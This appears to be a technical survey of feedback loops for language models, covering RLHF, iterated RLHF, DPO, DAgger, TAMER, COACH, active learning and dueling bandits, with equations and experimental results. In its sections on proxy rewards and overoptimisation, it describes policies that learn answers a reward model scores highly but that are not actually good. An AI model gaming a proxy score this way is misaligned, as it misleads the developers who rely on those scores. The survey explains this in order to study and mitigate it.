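# Feedback loops that adjust language model outputs during training and inference

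## What a feedback loop around a language model consists of

A language model's first output is often not the best it can produce, and a feedback loop is a way to get better ones. The model produces an output, some source of feedback assesses it, something in the system changes as a result, and the model produces another output. For example, a coding assistant can run a program it wrote, receive an error message and rewrite the program. This loop may take a minute and changes a single answer. A company can also collect ratings from its users and train the next version of its model on them, which may take weeks and changes the product for everyone.

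### Tokens, weights and context

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around it picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small predictions. For an input $x$ and an answer $y$ made of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$:

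$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Because of the random draw, the same question can bring a different answer on each try.

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that turn a text into those probabilities. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed during inference, which means running the trained model to produce an output. The model card of *Kimi K3*, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion weights and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens.

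The context, $c$, is the text the model can draw on while it generates. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the model's training data. The context holds the instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the answer so far, and each finished answer becomes part of the input to the next turn. Recent models have room for about a million tokens, but accuracy and recall fall as the context fills up.

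Letta, a company that builds software for AI agents, points out that two copies of one model can act like entirely different agents if their contexts differ. A developer can therefore change how a model behaves in future by changing either its weights or its context.

### RLHF in one pass

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of putting human feedback into the weights. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, and language model research uses its terms. The model being improved is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$ above, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs for each input.

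Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that later work took as its standard. They worked at OpenAI, started from the model GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors as labellers. The first step was imitation: labellers wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. In the second step labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$, meant to be higher for answers that people would prefer. For each pair of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training minimises

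$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the reward model puts the preferred answer well ahead.

The third step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the weights towards answers with higher scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the general objective, which in the notation used here is

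$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score, and the second is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The score is only a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality people want, so without the penalty, the policy may produce answers that score well but aren't good.

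After one pass through the feedback loop, labellers preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

This process is nearly static as a feedback loop. The third step repeats a cycle of generating, scoring and updating many times, but people finished ranking answers before it began, and the reward model stays fixed throughout. Most of the rankings were also of answers from earlier versions of the model, so they were not on-policy data, meaning outputs and feedback from the current version. As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could repeat the second and third steps with fresh comparisons, which is called iterated RLHF. Lambert describes leading models by 2026 as the product of many rounds of training.

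A cheaper source of feedback is a judge, an existing language model prompted to grade an answer or pick the better of two. The judge needs no preference data of its own. According to Lambert, judges still tend to do worse than purpose-built reward models on tests of predicting which answer is better.

### The five parts

Any loop of this kind has an output, a source of feedback, an update, a rule for what to keep and a rule for when to stop. Numbering the rounds $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, the first three parts are

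$$y_t \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x, c_t), \qquad f_t \sim F(x, y_t), \qquad (c_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) = U(c_t, \theta_t, x, y_t, f_t)$$

The policy uses its current weights and context to produce the answer $y_t$, the source $F$ returns the feedback $f_t$, and the update $U$ turns both into the context and weights of the next round. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026) study the version in which the weights never change. In that version, the context $c_t$ is the history of earlier attempts and the feedback on each.

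Their experiments tested how much the source of feedback matters. Models attempted problems repeatedly with no feedback, with criticism from a language model, with the results of running code, or with a statement of whether the answer was correct. The last is seldom available in real use, and they included it as an upper bound. On two sets of programming problems, accuracy averaged 66.4% without feedback, 73.4% when models criticised their own answers and 75.0% with test results. Feedback that always said "correct" or always said "incorrect", regardless of the answer, generally lowered scores.

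Good feedback does not guarantee a good update. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studies text tasks in which a program can check every constraint, so the feedback is correct and complete. Models still differed widely in how well they revised, even from identical first drafts, and larger models were not reliably better. Receiving an accurate error report, fixing the error and reaching a finished answer turned out to be separate abilities. The tasks were narrow, and feedback in ordinary use is vaguer, which presumably makes the update harder.

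A feedback loop also requires each update to affect the next output. This lets the loop build on its improvements, but also on its mistakes. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) isolates this link in an experiment with two arms. In the first, a model generated text chunk by chunk and trained on each chunk as it went, so the updated weights produced the text for the next update. Its output became almost entirely repetitive, scoring 0.99 on a measure of repetition. In the second, a frozen copy of the original model wrote all the text while another copy trained on it. The second copy's weights moved further from their starting values than the model's weights did in the first arm, but the damage was far smaller, and the repetition score stayed at 0.01. Both arms trained on machine-written text, but only in the first did the updated model write the text for its next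 update.

The keeping rule determines which result the system uses. The simplest rule is to take the latest answer, but a second draft can fix one fault and introduce another. Some methods consist of little more than a keeping rule. In best-of-N, the system samples N answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Earlier answers don't affect later ones, so there is feedback but no update. Tu and colleagues plot each model's best performance within 20 rounds. This measure favors the models, because a system in use has to know which round to stop at or return to.

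A stopping rule can end the loop when the output passes a test, after a fixed number of rounds, when spending reaches a limit, or when a person is satisfied. In the same experiments, most of the gain came in the early rounds.

### One failed test, three updates

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The first answer, $y_0$, sorts the list and returns the middle element. A test runs it on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The function returns 3 instead of 2.5 because it doesn't average the two middle elements of a list of even length. The feedback $f_0$ is the line "expected 2.5, got 3".

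The system can revise the text by putting $y_0$ and the error message into the context and asking for another attempt. This time $y_1$ averages the two middle elements, the test passes, and the user gets $y_1$. This kind of revision is guided refinement, because the test supplies outside information about the fault. If the model had only reread its own draft, as in Self-Refine, it would be self-refinement. The context changes here too, since an error message can only help if the model has it as input. But the draft and the message are discarded with the conversation, and only $y_1$ is kept. Another user who asks the same question a minute later may well get the faulty version.

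The system can instead make a lasting change to the context. It saves a note, such as "check list functions on lists of even length", and loads it into every later conversation with this user. The weights don't change. The note may help next week, when the user asks for a function that computes quartiles. The user can also read, correct or delete the note.

The developer can instead change the weights. The test result becomes a reward, 0 for $y_0$ and 1 for $y_1$, and training makes answers like $y_1$ more probable. A single failure would barely change the weights, so developers train on many problems at once. Tülu 3, an open model whose recipe Lambert describes, had a small training stage of this type, with roughly 10,000 prompts. Training produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and everyone who uses it gets the change without any note in the context.

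Now suppose the test was wrong and required 2. The revised text gives one user one bad function, the note may give that user several, and the checkpoint may pass the error on to everyone. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) makes the general point that how far a mistake spreads depends on where the system stores it, but adds that people can inspect a stored text, compare versions and roll it back, whereas weights are hard to interpret even for those who have them.

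Revising an output usually affects one answer, changing the context affects one user, and updating the weights affects everyone, but there are exceptions. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, separates the context of a particular user or task from the harness, which is the code and standing instructions that drive every copy of an agent. Adding a line to those instructions affects all users without changing the weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) also covers methods that train the weights in the middle of a single task. One kind of update can also feed another. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe a cycle in which outputs from one stage become training data for the next, so a revised function that passes its test may later be used to train the weights.

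Loops also differ in speed. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes changes a system makes during a task from changes it carries over to later tasks. The table places the main loops on that scale and lists their feedback, what they change, and their times as rough orders of magnitude.

| Loop | Source of feedback | What changes | Time between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
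| Self-refinement | The model's own criticism | Answer text ($y$) | Seconds to minutes |
| Guided refinement with tests | Test results and error messages | Answer text ($y$) | Seconds to minutes |
| Revision against a score | Reward model or judge | Answer text ($y$) | Seconds to minutes |
| Training during a task | The task's own data, or text the model generates | Weights ($\theta$), often only for that task | Seconds to minutes |
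| Human feedback on work in progress | The user | Answer text and context ($y$, $c$) | Seconds to hours |
| Memory and prompt revision | User corrections, task results, judges' scores | Stored context ($c$) | Minutes to days |
| Training on live users | Users' ratings and behaviour | Weights ($\theta$) | Hours to days |
| Iterated RLHF | Labellers who compare the newest policy's answers | Weights ($\theta$) and the reward model | Days to weeks |
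| One-pass RLHF | Labellers, through a fixed reward model | Weights ($\theta$) | No second round of human feedback |

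## Interactive and human-in-the-loop learning as the starting point

Researchers in robotics, web search and text classification built feedback loops around learning systems long before language models could follow instructions. Their methods differ mainly in what the person supplies: the right action, a live signal of approval, a label for an example the learner selects, a slightly better result, or a choice between two results. Each method has a counterpart in work on language models, sometimes under a new name.

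### DAgger

The simplest way to learn from an expert is to imitate recordings of the expert at work. The learner sees a state, the situation it must act in, and trains to choose the expert's action. For a language model, the state is the input plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. RLHF starts with this kind of imitation.

The recordings contain only states the expert reached. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can therefore compound, because one mistake can take the learner to a state unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away,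 so the learner never saw what to do when it stood right against one. It often got stuck there, even when trained on more recordings of the expert's games.

Suppose the learner picks a wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the expert's states, the task takes $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. With $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of a policy and $\pi^*$ for the expert, the guarantee for plain imitation is

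$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

The square arises because there are $T$ chances to make a first mistake, and up to $T$ steps can go wrong after it.

A toy case shows the growth exactly. A model writes a string of zeros and ones in which each symbol depends on the one before. Given a correct previous symbol, it slips with probability $\epsilon$. After a slip every later symbol is wrong, until a second slip happens to put the string right again. Symbol $t$ is wrong if the number of slips so far is odd, which has probability $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\big)$. Summing over the string gives

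$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}$$

expected mistakes, a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work by Kääriäinen. The table sets $\epsilon$ to 1%. Its last column supposes that the learner errs in 1% of the states it reaches itself, rather than 1% of the expert's.

| Steps ($T$) | Expected mistakes, plain imitation | Worst-case bound ($T^2\epsilon$) | Mistakes at 1% error on the learner's own states |
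|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.86 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 28.7 | 100 | 1 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 multiplies the mistakes of plain imitation by 3.6, but only doubles those in the last column.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is a way to get a low error rate on the learner's own states. The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. These labels join all the earlier data, the learner trains again on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. If the resulting policy errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of its own states, then

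$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound is linear in $T$. When one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ grows with $T$ and the bound is no better than before. The learner must also be able to reach a low $\epsilon$ on its own states, which are more varied than the expert's.

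Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space, with a person as the expert. Copying more of the expert's laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, but with DAgger it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each.

DAgger also collects more labels as it trains, which could explain part of these gains. A robotics experiment in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of extra labels from that of training on the learner's states. With 26,373 labels each, a robot trained on the expert's states succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes, and one trained on the learner's states succeeded in 87.8%. Even with four times as many labels, training on the expert's states reached only 78.8%. Nearly all of DAgger's gain came in its first round.

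Newer theory is more favorable to plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models on text. They analyzed how performance depends on the number of demonstrations, instead of taking an error rate as given. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and one policy serves for all steps, plain imitation can also achieve linear growth, and DAgger cannot improve on it without further assumptions. Quadratic growth is still possible if the expert acts partly at random, as people who write text presumably do. They also assume that the learner can represent the expert exactly. They expect online feedback to help in practice for reasons their assumptions leave out, such as better exploration, and the robot's results are consistent with that.

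A language model's own output becomes its input, so DAgger's central idea carries over. The 2010 experiments included a small text task, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, with each guess used as an input to the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The gain was modest, but each prediction used only one of the learner's earlier guesses, whereas a language model depends on everything it has written so far.

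*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to agents that repair software over many turns. Two student models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, learned from a larger teacher model. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the student's or the teacher's action ran, and the teacher labelled the turn either way. The teacher's share of the turns shrank during training. The students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults. That was nearly four percentage points more than with the strongest alternative, on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and trains to match the teacher's token probabilities.

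Mixing the teacher's choices with the student's helps because a weak student acting alone soon reaches states it can't recover from, where the teacher's labels are of little use. Ross and colleagues had the same problem when training a program to play Mario, as early versions produced a lot of data while stuck in one place.

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticizes DAgger for judging each state on its own and treating the expert as always right. In a long agent run, a mistake may be visible only from the whole run, and a teacher model makes mistakes too. The gains of Li and colleagues suggest that DAgger can still help despite these problems, at least for software tasks with a stronger teacher. The time needed from human experts may be a bigger obstacle. A person would have to read the history of a run before labelling each turn,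 so in practice the expert is usually another model.

### TAMER and COACH

People can often judge a performance they couldn't demonstrate themselves. Knox and Stone's TAMER system, introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), relies on this ability. A person watches the learner act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. From these signals $h$, the system trains a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the person's response to action $a$ in state $s$. After each signal it adjusts the model to reduce the error $h - \hat{H}(s,a)$, and at each step it takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The system doesn't update the model when the person gives no signal, since they may just have looked away.

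TAMER uses only the trainer's immediate response and does not plan ahead, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already takes an action's long-term effects into account. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so in fast tasks the system spreads the credit for a signal over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines. Automatic methods that searched directly for good policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing by the hundredth. Most of TAMER's trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve its play any further. *Deep TAMER* (2017), a later version with a deep neural network, learned a bowling video game from nine trainers. After 15 minutes, each trained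 system played at least as well as the trainers did on average.

The reward model in RLHF serves the same purpose as $\hat{H}$, but Ouyang and colleagues froze theirs before reinforcement learning began, whereas TAMER's model keeps learning while the person watches. TAMER also receives feedback within moments of an action, but a rating of a chatbot's answer covers hundreds of tokens without indicating which ones influenced it.

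TAMER chooses an action by scoring every option, which a language model's output space makes impossible. A Tetris piece has at most a few dozen possible placements, whereas a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens allows about $10^{52}$ answers of just ten tokens. A language model therefore has to propose candidates, and a reward model can only choose among them or push training towards the better ones.

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves, but had not tested it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Participants rated the dog's steps on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, some saw a bad dog, some an "alright" one and some a good one. In the third round, they all saw the same "alright" behavior. The first step in that round received an average rating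 of 9.8 from participants who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the alright one and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one.

Feedback of this kind resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ and then following the current policy, and $V^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward from following that policy all along. Suppose a bad route is worth 0, an alright one 6 and a good one 10. The alright route has an advantage of about 6 for a learner that usually takes the bad route, and about −4 for a learner that usually takes the good one. This explains why the sign changed in the experiment, but it doesn't explain every number, because a dog that was alright all along should have earned about zero and did not.

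COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this, does without a reward model. It uses the feedback $f$ to change the policy directly, with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, f \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. One of the researchers taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours this way, each in under two minutes.

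TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test the trainer had rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball. A later single reward for staying was weaker than TAMER predicted, so it lowered the estimate and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward strengthens the behaviour. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour under three kinds of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

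The dog experiment suggests that old ratings of a language model's answers can mislead. A user may give an answer a thumbs-up because it is better than the model's usual output, but find the same answer disappointing from a better model. Ratings of an earlier checkpoint may therefore reflect an outdated baseline. Comparisons should be less affected because the person sees both answers. Reinforcement learning on language models also weights answers by their advantage, but the training software computes the advantage from scores.

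COACH's speed is harder to reproduce with language models. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a person watching for two minutes saw about 3,600 decisions. In that time most people can read about 500 words, perhaps a single model answer.

### Active learning

In active learning, the system picks the examples that a person labels, so that limited human attention goes to the most useful ones. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) introduced a simple version called uncertainty sampling. A classifier estimates the probability that each text belongs to a category, and the person labels the texts with estimates closest to 0.5. The classifier then trains again and picks the next batch.

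Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on about 319,000 news story titles. They started with three examples of a category and added four labels at a time, up to about 1,000. To train an equally good classifier, uncertainty sampling needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling. Much of this difference is probably because the categories were very rare. A thousand random titles would contain, on average, less than one example of the rarest category.

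The gain can be much smaller when the categories are equally common. In an example from *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), a classifier separating baseball messages from hockey messages reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels with uncertainty sampling, compared with 73% with random sampling.

Uncertainty sampling can also select which prompts or pairs of answers labellers see, but uncertainty is harder to define for free text. An estimate of 0.5 from a binary classifier means that neither label is favoured, but a language model may spread its probability over many next tokens because there are many good ways to continue. Selecting samples strategically is also not guaranteed to help, and it did not in one later study of preference training.

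In principle, a learner can generate the examples to be labelled instead of selecting them from existing data. Lewis and Gale ruled this out for text because a person probably couldn't have understood what a program wrote. Settles describes an attempt with handwriting in which many of the generated images contained no recognisable character. Language models have removed this obstacle for text because they can write a clear question, or two readable answers that differ only in the respect the model needs to learn about.

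### Coactive learning and dueling bandits

Coactive learning doesn't require users to supply perfect answers, which they seldom do. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) describe a system that presents a result $y$ for an input $x$, and a user who returns a somewhat better one, $\bar{y}$. One of their examples is a person correcting a machine translation. They assume that the user's version closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between $y$ and the best possible result, with an allowance for errors.

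Their basic algorithm describes each result by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and scores it with weights $w$. After each round it moves the weights towards the user's version:

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(x, \bar{y}) - \phi(x, y)$$

Regret is the gap in value between the best result and the one presented. If the true value of a result is a weighted sum of its features and users meet the assumption exactly, average regret after $n$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $\alpha\sqrt{n}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap that users close. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. If users close a tenth of the gap instead of all of it, reaching the same bound takes 100 times as many rounds.

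Users can give feedback without typing a correction. Shivaswamy and Joachims used search records from 16 students and put the results each student had clicked at the top of the list. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

Conversations seem to give weaker signals. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for implicit feedback in chat logs because asking users directly can disrupt their work. Training on what users had objected to helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

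Dueling bandits require even less feedback. The system picks two out of $K$ options, and the user only indicates which is better. Search engines can collect these comparisons without users noticing by mixing the results of two ranking methods and counting clicks. According to *Dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2016), comparisons are easier to infer from such behaviour than scores, which tend to be biased and need careful calibration. *Multi-Dueling Bandits and Their Application to Online Ranker Evaluation* (2016) cites a finding that comparing ranking methods directly takes ten to a hundred times fewer observations than scoring each alone.

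In the standard model, the better of two options wins a comparison with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the best achievable total regret over $n$ rounds with $K$ options as on the order of $(K/\Delta)\log n$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest such margin. This bound is useful for comparing ten ranking methods, but if every possible answer is an option, $K$ is so large that the bound is useless. RLHF also learns from pairwise comparisons, but its reward model avoids this problem because comparing two answers also changes the predicted scores of similar answers.

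### Old loops under new names

Proposals for "dynamic" feedback on language models often apply one of these methods to a new kind of learner. Asking a teacher about the student's own outputs is DAgger's idea, whether the teacher returns an action or token probabilities. Updating a reward model while people use the system is close to TAMER. The table compares the older loops with their current counterparts.

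| Older method | Counterpart with language models | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | On-policy distillation, agents trained on teacher-labelled turns | The expert is usually another language model |
| TAMER | Reward model in RLHF | Scores whole answers, and is often frozen during training |
| COACH | Reinforcement learning weighted by advantage | Software computes the advantage from scores |
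| Active learning | Choosing prompts or answer pairs for labelling | The model can write readable questions itself |
| Coactive learning | Training on users' edits | The corrected text can also serve as a demonstration |
| Dueling bandits | Preference rankings | A reward model generalises across answers |

Coactive learning had already covered corrected translations in 2012, with a proven bound. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) nevertheless describes its work as the start of the theoretical study of learning from edits. It does add an analysis of how to fine-tune a language model when one edit can serve as a preference, a training example and a source of reward.

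Using a machine as the expert is not new either; the Mario experiment did it in 2010. Feedback in ordinary language is a bigger change. Knox and Stone considered verbal advice richer than approval signals, but many systems of the time required people to write advice in a programming or scripting language.

In every method above, a correction took effect only after an algorithm had adjusted the learner's parameters. The clearest change with language models is that they can read a correction in the context and act on it in their next answer, without any training. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) put wrong answers next to correct ones in the context, without explaining the errors. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.4% when models edited a wrong answer and by 1.6 points when they solved new problems. It also worked better than adding explanations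 in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task.

Developers can train models to make better use of corrections given in context, but DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover this case. The guarantee assumes that the learner trains on every correction collected so far, whereas a context window can hold only a limited number.

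## Collecting fresh feedback between rounds of training

In DAgger, an expert labels the situations the current learner reaches. Developers who train a language model on preferences can do something similar by collecting new feedback on the latest model's answers before each round of training.

### Why a fixed reward model stops working

During RLHF, the policy's answers become less and less like those the reward model learned from, and nobody has checked the reward model's scores on these new kinds of answers. Its errors don't cancel out, because training makes the answers it overrates more common and eliminates those it underrates.

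Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied over-optimisation without paying for huge numbers of human labels. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its labels, so they could look up the gold score of any answer. As a policy trains against a proxy, the gold score first rises and then falls, which is over-optimisation. Most of the later preference training experiments described here copy this design, so they measure "real quality" by another model's score.

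In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the accuracy of a fixed preference model on answers from a policy being trained against it. The accuracy fell as the answers drifted away from the comparisons the preference model had learned from.

How far a policy can usefully drift depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the real scores of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $D$ the permitted drift, measured as KL divergence from the starting policy, then the average gain in real score is at most

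$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{D,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given answer suits the prompt. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't favour the best answers very strongly. The second applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of that many random draws from a bell curve isn't very far above the average. Once $D$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, more drift cannot raise the bound, and it risks over-optimisation.

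The second limit grows slowly. With $p$ set to 1 for simplicity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion weights, and the best real score grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$. They picked or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy. Their theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about which answers are good. It doesn't cover choosing new pairs based on earlier feedback, which they leave to future work.

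### Iterated RLHF

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short video clips of simulated robots and video games while the learner was still training, and kept training the reward model on their choices. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic later applied the idea to a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), updating their models about once a week. According to Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the Anthropic team did this because its reward model had too little data on high-scoring answers to judge them reliably.

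Wolf and colleagues write one round of iterated RLHF as follows:

1. The newest policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. Labellers choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers combine these comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. They train a new reward model on the result, always from the same initial checkpoint.
5. They choose a starting point for the policy and train it against the new reward model.

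The new reward model was trained on answers like those the policy now produces, so its scores for these should be accurate at the start of the round. The scores become less accurate as training changes the policy's answers, until the next round.

The experiments ran for four rounds, each adding comparisons for 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million weights, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion replaced human labellers. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, for every method of combining the comparisons.

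Training the reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample, but training takes longer each round. DAgger also trains on all the data collected so far. Averaging the reward models from different rounds gave no clear advantage over using the latest one, at least with the smaller models.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable option. When the policy continued from its latest weights, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had also become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to choose between. Fresh feedback can correct the reward model, but it doesn't automatically undo what the policy has already learned.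 Restarting does undo it, but also discards any improvements from earlier training.

Gains levelled off after about three rounds. The models were very small and the labellers were simulated, so the number of useful rounds could easily differ for a large assistant.

### Iterative preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the RLHF objective, average reward minus a penalty for drift. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective is

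$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A policy therefore implies a reward. Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss removes $Z(x)$, because both answers have the same prompt, and leaves a loss for the policy itself:

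$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising it makes the preferred answer $y^+$ more likely relative to the rejected answer $y^-$ than it was under the reference policy.

Standard DPO is offline, which means that it uses a fixed set of answers and comparisons. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the usual iterative version:

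1. Train a separate preference model on the existing comparisons.
2. Have the current policy write several answers to each prompt in a new batch.
3. Use the preference model to pick the best and worst answer to each prompt.
4. Update the policy with DPO on these pairs, and return to step 2.

This method generates new answers each round but labels the pairs with a preference model that isn't updated. People can label the pairs in step 3 instead, which brings the method closer to iterated RLHF.

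Each round's policy also often becomes the next round's reference policy. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy preferences push the policy in a wrong direction, the next round measures drift from that policy, and the error can grow. That fits the trouble Wolf and colleagues had when they continued from the latest policy.

### Online and offline data

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training on four preference datasets, which covered summaries, chat answers, helpfulness and harmlessness. Both methods used the same loss function, which is closely related to DPO's. Offline training used the original pairs, while online training sampled new pairs from the current policy and used a fixed preference model to label them. The online policy generally performed better for the same amount of drift from the starting model, and its peak performance was higher on all four datasets.

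This result is not obvious, because the online arm had no additional judgements to learn from. Its preference model came from the same comparisons that the offline arm used.

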